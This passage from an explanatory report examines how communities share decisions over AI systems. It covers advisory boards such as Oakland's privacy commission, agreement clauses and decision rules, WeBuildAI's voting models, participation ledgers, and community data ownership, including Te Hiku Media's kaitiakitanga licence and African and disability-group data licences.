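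Oakland's ban on predictive policing shows that an advisory board can do more than approve proposals. Commissioners reviewing a crime analysis tool discovered that it had a predictive function, and they proposed a citywide ban rather than conditions for that one product. The proposal appears on the agenda in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *PAC July 2 Special Meeting Packet* (2020), and the council made it law six months later.

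The same commission also approved a good deal of police technology. In September 2020 it adopted a policy for Forensic Logic, a system police use to search crime records, and the police were still reporting on their use of it in 2025, according to the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Privacy Advisory Commission Meeting Agenda Packet* (2025). So a board can lend legitimacy to one tool while it stops another. The charge is strongest against boards that can neither publish nor refuse, because the developer benefits from their approval and loses nothing if they disapprove.

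Members can also resign, withdrawing the legitimacy their participation gave the company, as nine of Axon's advisers did. They can do this only once, however, and the company can carry on without them. The Markup reported in 2023 that Axon had bought a maker of military drones since the resignations.

### Who does the work

The California fact sheet reports no evidence that surveillance ordinances raised staffing costs. Costs are low partly because volunteers do much of the work. In 2021 Oakland's commission had no lawyer or investigator of its own, and its only staff support was the city's chief privacy officer, Joe DeVries, who had other duties. Seattle spent more. Its privacy office had a staff of 18, three of whom worked full time on the surveillance ordinance, and the officer in charge still called it "a slog".

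Advocates argue that early review can also save money. According to the fact sheet, Oakland officials spent hundreds of hours planning the surveillance hub in secret between 2008 and 2013, and the city wasted millions of dollars in federal grants and staff time when public anger forced it to scale back the project.

Seattle's final policies on plate readers, one for parking enforcement and one for police patrols, were 327 and 353 pages long. At two minutes a page, reading both would take almost 23 hours. Lee found contradictions and omissions in many such reports, so members could not safely skim them. The city did not pay members, so the work was left to people whose employers or savings could support them.

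Oakland's commissioners were worn out by the summer of 2021. DeVries suggested that a few of them form a working group with the police to sort out the missing records, but nobody offered to join. Two privately asked Hofer whether they should resign in protest. One commissioner, Reem Suleiman, said none of them had the time to investigate, and asked what use the commission was if its information was wrong. DeVries thought departments had made mistakes rather than tried to obstruct the commission. Hofer concluded that volunteers could not do the job without an inspector general, a full-time official with access to the raw data.

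Burnt-out volunteers are hard to replace. In July 2026, the agenda for Oakland's commission listed six commissioners for nine seats. The commission needs five to hold a meeting, so if two are absent, it cannot meet to review anything.

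## How can developers and a community share decisions on one system?

A developer and a community should first write down which decisions they will share. The usual document is a memorandum of understanding, in which two organisations set out what each will do. Many memoranda are not legally binding, so a community that wants an enforceable veto needs a contract, or a memorandum stating that particular clauses bind both sides.

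### What the agreement should settle

The clauses below are hypothetical. They continue the example of the tenants' repairs chatbot, with a tenants' association as the developer's partner.

| Question | Clause in plain words |
|---|---|
| Who decides what? | The association decides which topics the chatbot covers and which conversations the developer may keep. The developer chooses the model and writes the code. Release and any new use of the data need both signatures. |
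| What must the developer disclose? | It sends test results, complaints and planned changes 21 days before a decision, and the association may show them to an adviser. |
| How do they settle disagreements? | The two sides meet within 14 days. If that fails, a mediator they have both chosen has 30 days. The disputed feature stays off in the meantime. |
| Who owns the result? | The developer owns the code. The association owns the test questions its members wrote and may reuse them. Neither side may sell the conversations. |
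| What happens when the system changes? | A new version has to pass the association's tests before tenants use it. The agreement ends after two years unless both sides renew it. |
| How does either side leave? | Either side can leave with 60 days' notice. The developer pays any fees it owes, deletes the stored conversations and stops using the association's name. |

The rule that a disputed feature stays off may matter more than the choice of mediator. If the feature stayed on, the developer would benefit from delay, as Oakland's police did when they kept using number plate readers during the dispute over records.

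The exit clause lets the association leave but doesn't stop the chatbot, so a threat to leave would put little pressure on the developers. If leaving also cancelled the association's signature on the release, the threat would be serious, but tenants who relied on the chatbot would lose it. The two sides could compromise by letting the current version run for six months with no new features.

A city that buys a system can put similar terms in the purchase contract. *The urban right to AI* groups such terms under four headings: disclosure and decision boundaries, access for auditors, data governance, and updates, including renewed approval and an end date.

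Standard wording may not suit every community. At one of Mushkani and colleagues' workshops in Montréal, a participant said that "differential privacy alone does not answer the cultural questions". Differential privacy adds statistical noise to results so that nobody can pick out one person's data, but it would not show a developer which stories a community considers private. The workshops also led the team to call for role charters, which define each participant's responsibilities.

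### Choosing a decision rule

The partners also have to agree on how to make each shared decision. Four rules are common, and one project can use all of them.

| Rule | How it works | Decisions it suits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Discussion continues until nobody still objects | The system's purpose, or the meaning of a sensitive label | The most patient or confident people get their way |
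| Majority vote | The option with more than half the votes wins | Choices between options everyone can accept, such as which feature to build next | The same minority loses every time |
| Delegation | The group hands a decision to a few people, within limits | Technical work and urgent repairs | The delegates drift away from what the group wanted |
| Veto on named matters | Either partner can stop a decision | Release, new uses of the data, sale of the system | A stalemate, which favours whoever prefers things as they are |

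A majority vote shares power only if neither side holds most of the seats. If the developer holds five of nine seats, it can win every vote even though the process looks democratic. Requiring approval from a majority of the developer's members and a majority of the community's members would prevent this.

Voting has other problems, according to *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (2024). The project's managers write the list of options and decide how much each vote counts, and giving everyone an equal vote is also a choice. In the work's example, a system that looks for cancer in scans, doctors' votes should count for more than ethicists' votes. Doctors are the right people to decide whether a scan shows a tumour, but patients have as strong a claim as doctors to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one more cancer.

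Discussion before a vote helps, but some disagreement usually remains. In one of the studies behind *The urban right to AI*, 28 Montréal residents rated and ranked pictures of streets, partly in small groups. Discussion brought their views closer on some criteria but not on others. They generally agreed more about visible qualities than about whether a street was inclusive.

The agreement should also specify how to count neutral responses. Another of the Montréal studies adjusted an image generator using 37,710 comparisons collected with 30 community organisations. Residents at a workshop then compared its pictures with those of the original model. They preferred the adjusted model in 700 judgments and the original in 300, and were neutral in 1,100. A developer could truthfully report that residents preferred the adjusted model in 70 per cent of the judgments that expressed a preference,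 or in a third of all judgments.

The partners can set different rules for pausing a system and restarting it. In the chatbot example, either partner could pause the service alone if it gave tenants dangerous advice about a gas leak, but both would have to sign before it restarted. The restart rule is stricter because a mistaken restart could injure someone, which is worse than tenants losing the service for a few days.

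### Letting models vote

None of these rules suits decisions that a system makes many times a day, because people cannot meet for each one. 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh, had this problem. Its volunteers drive donated food to organisations such as food pantries, and someone has to choose a recipient for each donation, which also determines how far a volunteer drives. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year helping people connected with the service design an algorithm to recommend recipients, which they describe in *WeBuildAI*.

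Each participant built a computer model of their own priorities, and the models voted on each donation. The participants were three employees, six donors, eight people from recipient organisations and six volunteers, according to *Social Choice and AI* by Procaccia (2026), a member of the team.

To build a model, a participant compares pairs of possible recipients and says which should get the food. A program then works out how much weight the person gives to each feature of a recipient. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are three pantries:

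- A is 2 miles away and last received food one week ago.
- B is 6 miles away and last received food five weeks ago.
- C is 12 miles away and last received food nine weeks ago.

One recipient's model subtracts 0.1 points for each mile and adds 0.2 for each week of waiting. It gives A 0 points, B 0.4 and C 0.6, so it ranks C first. A volunteer's model subtracts 0.2 points for each mile and adds 0.1 for each week. It gives A −0.3 points, B −0.7 and C −1.5, so it ranks A first.

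People do not always answer consistently, so the method treats each score as the centre of a bell curve with a variance of one half. The difference between two scores then has a variance of 1, so the standard normal curve gives the probability that the person prefers one pantry to another. For the recipient, C scores 0.6 points higher than A, which gives a 73 per cent chance of choosing C. The program finds the weights that make the person's actual answers most likely.

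The models' rankings are combined by the Borda rule. With three pantries, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a third place none. Here is an invented vote by seven models:

| Models | Ranking | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two volunteers and a donor | A, B, C | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| One employee | B, A, C | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| One recipient | B, C, A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
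| Two other recipients | C, B, A | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| **Total** | | **7** | **9** | **5** |

A has the most first-place votes, but B wins because no model ranks it last. Weighting the votes differently can change the result. If the volunteers' and donor's votes counted double because they supply the driving and the food, A would win by 13 points to 12.

The team chose the Borda rule partly because the models make mistakes. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) reports that many participants answered up to 100 comparisons, and that their models predicted such choices with roughly 90 per cent accuracy. Procaccia explains that these errors are unlikely to reverse the order of two options if their Borda scores are far enough apart. The errors could reverse the order in a close vote like the invented one.

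Lee and colleagues tested the finished algorithm on records of past donations. It distributed food more equitably than the human dispatchers had, without hurting efficiency. Participants were confident that the models represented their beliefs and saw the algorithm as fair. One called it "certainly more fair than somebody sitting at a desk" trying to work it out alone. Building the models also revealed inconsistencies in how the nonprofit's managers made decisions.

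The participants set the priorities, which gave them more say than most consultations do. But the researchers designed the method, and the nonprofit's staff still chose each recipient, because the algorithm only makes recommendations. The researchers compared the algorithm with dispatchers on past donations, so they could not test whether staff would follow the recommendations or whether volunteers would accept the drives.

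The models also capture only preferences between the available options. A pantry could say it should come before another pantry, but not that the service needs more vans. *What if I Don’t Like any of the Choices?* uses the example of algorithms that assign students to schools to argue that relying on individual preferences may hold back social justice, and that people need more expressive ways to take part.

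If 60 per cent of the models always favour nearby pantries and 40 per cent always favour neglected ones, the larger group could win every vote on where to send a delivery. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) proposes a ranking rule that aims for proportional results over a series of decisions, so the smaller group's choice would win some of the time.

Participants can also set an algorithm's rules directly, without building models of themselves. In *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), a citizens' committee chose the kinds of impact that mattered for a public budget. Members voted online on how to split the money between those categories and individual votes, and how much weight to give each category. The algorithm then used their answers to choose the projects.

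Contributing a component to an AI system does not automatically give someone a vote on decisions about it. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) describes AI systems assembled from models that different people contribute, and suggests that these models could vote by the Borda rule, as in Pittsburgh. However, the researchers made all the decisions about how to assemble and run the systems they tested.

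### Tying a complaint to a change

A community can win a change to a system and lose it when the developer updates the model. In *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, Mushkani proposes a Participation Ledger to prevent this, a shared record that links participants' contributions to the developer's changes. The ledger is a specification with little field testing. Mushkani checked that sample entries fitted its data format, but reports no long-term use in a public service.

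The record takes the form of an influence graph, a network in which each entry points to the entries that led to it. Mushkani illustrates it with an invented case of a city that uses an image generator to consult residents about a waterfront:

1. Participants notice that pictures of a promenade leave out continuous wheelchair-accessible paths. A facilitator records the complaint as a contribution, along with the terms of consent and payment.
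2. The developers alter the standard prompt and add a filter that requires ramps and continuous paths. They record this as a change and link it to the complaint.
3. The change gets a test, consisting of a fixed set of prompts and a scoring guide that participants have defined.
4. Version 1 of the model passes the test. Version 2 fails it, and the ledger now contains both results.
5. A steward, someone authorised to act for the community, issues a capability voucher. This pauses image generation until the developers have fixed the problem and the system passes again.
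6. The people who contributed the test receive a participation credit for catching the fault.

The test lets developers check after every update for the missing paths that residents complained about in the workshop, so residents don't have to notice the problem again. Some tests can run automatically, while others need people to score the results, which costs money each time.

A voucher can also set conditions, such as requiring human review of certain outputs. Its force depends on which organisation has adopted the ledger. For example, a city could switch off its own copy of the image generator but could not stop the supplier from selling the same model elsewhere. If the developer appoints the steward, the power to pause may be no stronger than a seat on an advisory board the developer has picked.

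The organisation decides how to turn credits into money. For example, it might pay £30 each time a resident's test catches a fault. That could tempt people to submit dozens of trivial tests, so Mushkani suggests caps, quality checks and a rule that a test must stay in use for several releases before it earns anything.

The developer could still leave an awkward complaint out of the ledger. Each entry has a digital fingerprint, so anyone who can inspect the ledger can detect later tampering, but the fingerprints can't be used to detect a complaint that was never entered. Mushkani proposes having stewards co-sign changes, or blocking any release that lacks a linked test. The ledger also links people to their complaints, which poses a risk to them, so it allows pseudonyms and group credits.

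Mushkani offers a template clause for public contracts that would require the supplier to provide an up-to-date copy of the ledger, including the test results and any vouchers in force, with every release and major update. Failing to do so would be a material breach.

Mushkani looked for five kinds of evidence in documents from each of four urban planning projects to see what the ledger would need to record.

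| Evidence | Clearly reported | Partly reported | Not specified |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the project recruited people | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Who played which role | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| What participants consented to | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| How the project paid them | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Which contributions led to which changes | 0 | 3 | 1 |

None of the four projects clearly documented how a contribution led to a change. Mushkani had co-written papers on three of them, so even researchers with a strong interest in participation had not kept such records. The analysis covers only what the documents report, and some projects may have paid people or acted on their ideas without recording it. Mushkani plans to interview 8 to 15 purchasing staff, community stewards and engineers to learn which parts of the ledger they could realistically use.

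### What participants decided in recent projects

Wang, Epps and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Abolition?*, let community members shape the tests for a system before anyone had chosen a model. They interviewed nine practitioners of restorative and transformative justice, which deal with harm by repairing it and addressing its causes instead of punishing the offender. They then discussed their findings with six of the nine. The team used the practitioners' values to write 12 questions to ask about a language model's answers, such as whether the answer avoids words like "punishment" and whether it recognises when the police or courts could make things worse.

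The team plans to use the simplest and most accessible model that meets these standards. The practitioners' values therefore help decide which model is good enough, although the researchers wrote the questions and designed the scoring. The work was still under way when Wang and colleagues described it.

Participants in *AMINA* had a narrower role. The researchers interviewed 27 people from 17 charitable groups run by Iranian immigrants, and derived four design goals for an AI assistant. It should help with everyday tasks, recognise unregistered groups, counter misinformation, and be usable by people with different languages and technical skills. After setting these goals, the researchers held a two-hour online co-design session, where nine people listed expectations, invented typical users and sketched features. Seven people later tried a prototype.

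The participants' ideas directly shaped the assistant's features, but the researchers had already set its goals. Those goals probably reflected real needs, because they came from the interviews and the lead researcher had more than ten years' experience in charity work. The participants were not paid.

The session also exposed a conflict that a decision rule could have addressed. Donors wanted detailed expense reports, photographs and frequent updates, but the people who ran the groups said this reporting was among their most laborious tasks. An assistant can draft reports faster, but the groups might have preferred donors to ask for less. More publicity could also endanger the groups, some of which had been falsely accused of links to the Iranian state and kept a low profile. Giving each group a veto over what the assistant publishes about it would suit this case better than a majority vote.

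Students have helped write rules for AI at several universities. A university is a good setting for shared decisions because individual students cannot opt out of its rules. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models* reports that in its experiments, collective governance was more useful for systems that serve a whole institution than for personal assistants.

In July 2024, the American University in Bulgaria hosted a planning workshop for a project with five other universities, according to AUBG (2024). Thirty-eight students acted as facilitators, and participants discussed recommendations and voted on them by show of hands. People Powered, which supported the project, reports in *Who Should Decide the Future of AI?* that administrators then "expressed a readiness" to implement the recommendations in full. That statement does not show that they implemented them. The students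 and other participants decided what to recommend, but the administrators kept the power to adopt it. *Deliberating AI*, by Whoolery and Lucas (2025), who worked at two of the universities, mentions setbacks and difficulty handling power dynamics within the institutions.

The University of Turku in Finland involved more students but gave them a similar role. In April 2026, 470 students met online in 86 small groups, and each group had to produce three recommendations on the use of AI in their studies, according to the university's *Clear guidelines and training on the use of AI*. The university's management would decide what to do with the recommendations. A university could transfer more authority by promising beforehand to adopt any lawful recommendation that won, say, two-thirds of the votes.

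## What changes when a community owns the data or the model?

If a community owns a dataset, a developer needs its permission to use it, so the community can refuse, set terms or, in some cases, withdraw permission later. People who only advise, such as members of an advisory board, have to persuade whoever makes the decision. When students at the University of Turku made recommendations about AI, the university's management still decided what to do with them.

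Ownership gives a community control only over what it owns. In the hypothetical speech recognition project, the company put the recordings into a larger multilingual model and told the speakers' association afterwards. If the association had owned the recordings and licensed them only for the voice assistant, the company would have broken the licence. To stop the clinic from buying the finished system, the association would have had to own the model or include conditions about the model in the licence.

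Whether an owner can withdraw data depends on how it shared them. If the association kept the model on its own computers and let others send in audio to transcribe, it could cut off a user at any time. If it published the recordings for download, people would still have their copies after it withdrew them.

### Indigenous data sovereignty and the CARE principles

Indigenous peoples have developed the case for community ownership furthest. Data sovereignty usually means that data fall under the laws of the country that stores them, so American law would govern recordings of Māori elders on a server in Virginia. Te Mana Raraunga's *Our Data, Our Sovereignty, Our Future* defines Indigenous data sovereignty as the idea that data should fall under the laws of the nation they came from. The group, also called the Māori Data Sovereignty Network, wants Māori data to come under Māori governance. The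 movement's concerns include how data about Indigenous communities, knowledge and lands are collected, owned and stewarded, according to the law journal *JIPEL Volume 12 Issue 3* (2023).

The right belongs to a people as a whole. Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, points out that individual data rights do little to stop technology companies from drawing conclusions about groups. For example, a hundred speakers could each consent to a recording without anyone asking whether their tribe wanted an outside company to have a synthetic voice in its dialect.

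In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, published four principles under the acronym CARE:

- **Collective benefit.** Indigenous peoples should gain from the use of the data.
- **Authority to control.** They should govern data about them, including who may use the data and for what.
- **Responsibility.** Those who work with the data should show how their work supports the people concerned.
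- **Ethics.** Indigenous peoples' rights and wellbeing should come first at every stage, including later reuse.

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance wrote the CARE principles to complement the FAIR principles, which call for scientific data to be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A speech dataset that any laboratory can download and combine with others fits the FAIR principles well, but it could still violate the CARE principles if the speakers had no say in its release and gained nothing from it.

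### How Te Hiku Media taught computers te reo Māori

Te Hiku Media, a charitable radio station and technology organisation in Kaitāia, in the far north of New Zealand, belongs collectively to five tribes. Hickey (2022) reports that 90 per cent of Māori schoolchildren spoke te reo, the Māori language, in 1913, but only 12 per cent of Māori did by 1985. The station has broadcast in te reo since 1990 and kept its recordings, many of them interviews with elders who grew up speaking the language.

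Te Hiku's own history, *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022), traces its move into technology to two resolutions that elders and other native speakers passed at a meeting in May 2013. Staff digitised thousands of hours of tape and began to transcribe interviews, but the work was very slow. In 2018 Te Hiku won public funding to teach computers to transcribe.

A speech recognition system learns from recordings paired with the correct text. To collect recordings, Te Hiku contacted every Māori community group it could find, including dance troupes and canoe-racing teams, and offered $5,000 to the group that submitted the most. In ten days, about 2,500 people made some 200,000 recordings, totaling 310 hours, according to MIT Technology Review's *A new vision of artificial intelligence for the people* (2022). One educator, Te Mihinga Komene, read 4,000 phrases. She recalled Te Hiku's promise to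 act as guardian of the recordings: "We look after it, but you still own your audio."

The $5,000 prize helped, but so did nearly thirty years of local radio. A company that offered the same prize but had no history in the community would probably have collected much less data.

*Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that the training data for later models grew from about 400 hours to 5,000, and the word error rate fell from 27 per cent to 10. This rate counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words in the correct transcript. In September 2024, Waatea News' *Peter Lucas Jones ranked with AI elite* put the system's accuracy at 92 per cent, better than similar attempts by large technology companies. Te Hiku built its own test set for te reo, and these figures would not apply to a different set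 of recordings.

Leoni and colleagues, who all work for Te Hiku, also describe a model that the organisation held back. It had a lower word error rate than its predecessor but no longer transcribed the local accent reliably. Native speakers in the far north often pronounce "wh" as "h", so that "whakarongo" (to listen) sounds like "hakarongo". Earlier models still spelled such words correctly, but the new one sometimes turned "whakamua" (forward) into "haka mua", which makes no sense. The language specialists would not accept this, because Te Hiku is accountable to the five tribes whose speech this is.

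The team accepted another new error, in which the model confused "ko" and "kua", because either word could be grammatical in those sentences. They suspected that 930 extra hours of English had caused the "wh" problem, so they added about 90 hours of the community's recordings, which contain many regional accents, and more than 500 hours of synthetic audio that switches between the two languages. That fixed the problem well enough to release the model, and the error rate fell further.

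A commercial developer could also hire language specialists and might have caught the same fault. But at Te Hiku the specialists could stop the release even though the headline score had improved. The inland speakers in the hypothetical project had nobody with that power.

### A licence based on guardianship

Te Hiku calls itself the kaitiaki, or guardian, of the recordings rather than their owner, and its licence is based on kaitiakitanga, the duty of guardianship. Like an owner, a guardian decides who may use the data, but it has obligations to the speakers, their ancestors and their descendants, and is not free to sell. Under the licence, Te Hiku manages the data, and any tools made from them, according to Māori custom, and benefits return to the source of the data.

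Te Hiku does not release the data openly. Developers can use its tools through Papa Reo, a language platform, but must first sign a legally binding agreement. According to Kukutai, they may not use the platform for surveillance or tracking, to build collections of Māori text or speech, or to mine Māori data. Under Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, developers keep guardianship of the data they submit for processing and can choose whether to share it to improve the service. Te Hiku contrasts this with Google's terms, which let the company create derivative works from what people upload.

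Other holders of Māori recordings have set terms for Te Hiku in turn. RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (September 2024) listed the conditions for Te Hiku's use of a set of broadcast recordings. Nobody was to make money from the access, any reuse needed agreement, and there would be a review of how well the tools handled dialect.

Gazibara's *Big Tech threatens Maori language rights* reports that several companies have tried to buy rights to Te Hiku's data and that Te Hiku has turned them down. Its head, Peter-Lucas Jones, objected that companies wanted to "sell our language back to us as a service". But Te Hiku can refuse only on behalf of its own archive. ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, reports that an American translation company asked Māori speakers and academics directly for voice recordings. Te Hiku's team called this data theft, but any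 speaker was free to accept.

Karaitiana Taiuru, who has written Māori data sovereignty licences, identifies the company as Lionbridge and is less sympathetic to Te Hiku. Taiuru argues that Māori have commercialised their own language for years, and that nobody speaks out until an outsider threatens a Māori-owned business.

### Te Hiku in 2026

Te Hiku owns its tools but depends on the state for much of its money. In 2019 the government awarded it NZ$13 million for Papa Reo, according to Scoop's *Te Hiku Media awarded $13 million for language platform*. *Teaching the machines to speak* (2025) describes Papa Reo as a seven-year programme, so the grant should run out around the end of 2026. New Zealand's business and innovation ministry, MBIE, also funds a Te Hiku project to use its bilingual transcription in climate research.

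Funding for Te Hiku's radio work has become less certain. Te Māngai Pāho, which funds Māori broadcasting, has offered up to $850,000 for news work by Te Hiku and a national news hub. But the agency expected to lose $16 million in 2026/27, about a quarter of its total funding. In May the government set aside $48 million over four years for Māori broadcasting, according to the New Zealand Government's *Budget invests in the future of te reo Māori* (2026). That averages $12 million a year. The radio archive made the speech recognition possible, so cuts to broadcasting would eventually affect the technology too.

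Kukutai noted in 2024 that New Zealand had no Māori data sovereignty law, and in June 2026 Māori experts were still warning that stronger protections were needed (Husband, 2026, *Digital Colonisation 2.0*). In November the technologist Amber Craig told an Indigenous technology summit that Māori data should stay in Māori hands (Hill, 2026, *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*). Like Te Hiku, Craig prefers stewardship to ownership.

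### Three disability organisations write their own licences

Te Hiku had an archive, engineers and millions of dollars, whereas the three disability organisations studied in *Terms of Care* (Choksi, Huda and colleagues, 2026) had a worksheet and some help. Three of the study's five researchers work for Microsoft. The organisations represent people with dwarfism or visual impairments, groups that image generators often portray badly. Each signed a contract that included payment, and each compiled 400 photographs showing what it considered good representation of its members, annotated for training and testing AI.

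Choksi and colleagues interviewed the project lead from each organisation for about 90 minutes, then held a 90-minute class on copyright and licences. Afterwards, each lead spent an hour with a researcher filling in the worksheet. It began with questions about the organisation's hopes and values, then offered a choice between two licences from Creative Commons, a nonprofit whose standard licences are free for anyone to use. CC0 gives up all rights. CC BY-SA lets people reuse and adapt a work if they credit its source and share their own version on the same terms. All three leads chose CC BY-SA and added clauses of their own.

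| Organisation | What it permitted | What it barred |
|---|---|---|
| First (visual impairments, Kenya) | Research, AI training and testing, accessibility work, socially beneficial products | Changing the images, use without credit, pornography, defamation, surveillance |
| Second | Media, research, education and AI development, with commercial use under consideration | Surveillance, including face recognition and military or police use, stigmatising content, discriminatory profiling, re-identifying people |
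| Third (dwarfism) | Uses that represent people with dwarfism fairly and respectfully | Media, for-profit companies, and any pharmaceutical or entertainment use |

The bans reflect each group's experience. The Kenyan organisation had seen people turn pictures of disabled people into memes, and many of its members are children. The organisation for people with dwarfism had long refused to let companies use its materials to market treatments. It also named wrestling, circuses and costumed characters that perpetuate stereotypes. A lawyer drafting a general-purpose licence would be unlikely to think to ban these uses.

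The three organisations had less freedom than Te Hiku in one respect. By the time they discussed terms, they had already agreed in their contracts to publish the dataset, so they could not easily decide after the class on copyright to keep the photographs private. Creative Commons licences are also irrevocable, so an organisation can stop distributing its images but cannot cancel the rights of people who already have copies.

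The added clauses are also hard to reconcile with the underlying licence, CC BY-SA, which is meant to let people adapt a work, including for profit. One organisation barred changes and another barred use by companies. Developers routinely crop photographs before training a model, but doing so with the Kenyan photographs might breach a licence that expressly allows training.

The project leads also had doubts. The Kenyan lead asked whether the terms were "just suggestions in the hope" that users would respect them, and whether Hugging Face, the website where developers share datasets, would check. The lead from the dwarfism organisation asked who would act if someone misused a picture. It was some comfort that Hugging Face users are probably familiar with licences. The leads also worried about which country's law would apply and whether broad categories could allow harmful uses or exclude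 good ones. Choksi and colleagues agree that a licence cannot guarantee proper use. They did not follow the datasets after release, so there is no evidence yet on whether users comply.

### African licences that charge outsiders

Many African researchers want local people to use their data freely but do not want richer companies abroad to take most of the value. *Swivuriso* (2025), which presents a South African speech dataset, warns that applying standard licences everywhere can undermine community ownership. An open licence treats a student in Limpopo and a company in California alike, although only the company has the computing power to make much use of the data.

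The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL) gives African researchers data with few conditions, but requires commercial users from outside developing regions to contribute something in return. *Mafoko* (2025), a collection of technical vocabulary in South African languages, uses this licence.

Rajab, Aremu and colleagues (2025), in *The Esethu Framework*, present a stricter version. Anyone may use their dataset for research, but companies must sign a separate agreement and pay a fee, which the partners waive for African firms. The partners must spend all the proceeds on new data in isiXhosa, which has about eight million native speakers, or in other African languages.

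Deciding which companies count as African was difficult. Rajab and colleagues accept firms registered and headquartered in an African country, and firms elsewhere whose largest shareholding is African. As worded, the rule seems to exempt a Nairobi subsidiary of an American company.

The income is still hypothetical. Rajab and colleagues project that reinvested fees could expand the dataset from 10 hours to 893 in a year. They assume that monthly income starts at 1 per cent of what the dataset cost to make and grows by 20 per cent a quarter. On those figures alone, a year's income would be about 16 per cent of the original cost, enough for fewer than two more hours of speech at the same price, so the 893-hour projection must depend on other assumptions.

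Rajab and colleagues paid the eight speakers who recorded the first dataset, and say that the framework leaves ownership with the language community. But the published clauses set out the rights of the partners who made the dataset, and give isiXhosa speakers no vote on who gets a licence or what it costs. The speakers benefit from the arrangement without controlling it, so it ranks no higher on Arnstein's ladder than any other project in which professionals decide.

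### Data trusts and data cooperatives

A community that wants its members to control a dataset needs a legal body to hold it. In a data trust, trustees hold the data and have a duty to act in the beneficiaries' interests. In a data cooperative, members pool their data and decide together who may use the data and how to share the returns. Individual trusts and cooperatives can vary. The table compares both with other arrangements.

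| Arrangement | Who holds legal title | Who decides on a request | What a contributor can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory board | The developer or public body | The developer, after hearing advice | Advise, publish or resign |
| Data trust | The trustees | The trustees | Sue if the trustees breach their duty, but usually not vote |
| Data cooperative | The cooperative, or members who license their data to it | Members, usually with one vote each, or a board they elect | Vote, stand for the board, or leave |
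| Te Hiku Media | Contributors keep their own audio and Te Hiku acts as guardian | Te Hiku, following Māori custom | Hold Te Hiku to its promises, through the tribes or directly |
| Esethu | The partners that made the dataset | The partners | Take paid work on new data |

Suppose 200 speakers have pooled their recordings, and a call-centre company offers $10,000 for a licence to train software that monitors its staff. If the speakers run a cooperative and 150 of them want the money, it would probably accept, and the other 50 would be bound by the vote unless they could take their recordings out first. If a trust holds the recordings, the trustees could refuse on behalf of everybody if they thought the software would harm speakers who work in call centres. A cooperative gives members more power, but a trust with good trustees may protect a minority better.

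Trusts also face a legal obstacle in Europe. Choksi and colleagues note that people cannot currently transfer some data protection rights to a trustee, such as the right to have data erased. They add that both models tend to need legal expertise and staff that small organisations lack, which is why the researchers began with licences. INSIGHT's Data Trust Advisory Board is not a trust in this sense, because the hospitals keep legal control of the eye scans.

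### Where ownership runs out

A licence works only if the community has a right to license, and copyright often gives it none. Nobody can hold copyright in a language. Copyright protects particular recordings and texts for a limited time, and its first owner is usually whoever wrote the text, took the photograph or arranged the recording. An anthropologist's notes on a ceremony may therefore belong to the anthropologist's heirs. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples supports Indigenous control of traditional knowledge, but Kukutai calls the lack of enforceable intellectual property rights a formidable barrier.

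Some communities label material they do not own. The Passamaquoddy people of northeastern North America have attached digital labels to 1890 wax cylinder recordings held by the Library of Congress. The labels set out the community's own conditions for access and use. They have no legal force, but Kukutai argues they help institutions that want to behave well.

A contract does not depend on copyright, so Te Hiku can require its users to sign one. But a contract binds only the people who sign it, and a developer can get data elsewhere. OpenAI trained Whisper, a speech recognition model, on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. According to *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023), that included 1,381 hours of te reo, more than four times what Te Hiku's volunteers had recorded in ten days. Te Hiku's team responded with *OpenAI’s Whisper is another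 case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). On Hugging Face, mmitchell proposed retraining and re-releasing Whisper without the Māori data, in *Māori language governance & removal*. The first reply pointed out that the request was on the page of an English-only version.

Enforcing a licence costs money even when the breach is clear. The owner has to notice the breach, prove that a model learned from its data, and pay a lawyer, perhaps in another country. An association that earns $10,000 a year from licences would be foolish to spend $50,000 on a lawsuit over one of them. Companies can work this out, so a licence is likely to have more effect on those that care about their reputation.

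Communities also build on other people's technology. Te Hiku based its first model on Mozilla's DeepSpeech design and later moved to one from the chip company Nvidia. A group without powerful computers may also have to send its recordings to a cloud provider for training. To test their isiXhosa data, Rajab and colleagues used it to adjust a small part of a speech model from Meta, which cut the word error rate from 35.6 to 31.0 per cent on 40 minutes of speech by two people. Meta released that model for non-commercial use only, so an African company could get the isiXhosa data free of charge and still have no right to sell a product based on the improved model.

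Dependence on a few large firms may also change a community project's purpose. The Platform Cooperativism Consortium (2026), which supports online businesses owned by their workers and users, has announced research on whether community-owned AI projects can keep their democratic values in such a market. The researcher argues that this requires structural changes in finance, governance and infrastructure.

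### Does restricting data hurt the language?

Supporters of open data worry instead that a licence meant to protect a language could speed its decline. Companies build tools for languages that have many speakers and plenty of data, so a small language is already an unattractive market. If a developer must also pay a fee, sign an agreement and wait for an answer, it may leave the language out. People who speak it at home will then use English with their phones, and their children may grow up with less of it.

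There is some evidence that community control can limit access to data and knowledge, sometimes even within the community. On its page *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2023), Te Hiku explains that its team is too small to answer every request and gives priority to Indigenous communities. *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* concedes that people sometimes withhold Indigenous knowledge even from the community it came from, so it isn't passed to the next generation. Taiuru complains that the Māori who coined terms for Android phones and Samsung printers did not share the words, so other speakers could not adopt them. Rajab and colleagues report that one project translated more than 5,000 sentences of Oshindonga, a Namibian dialect, but left them unpublished because no licence would have benefited the people who produced them.

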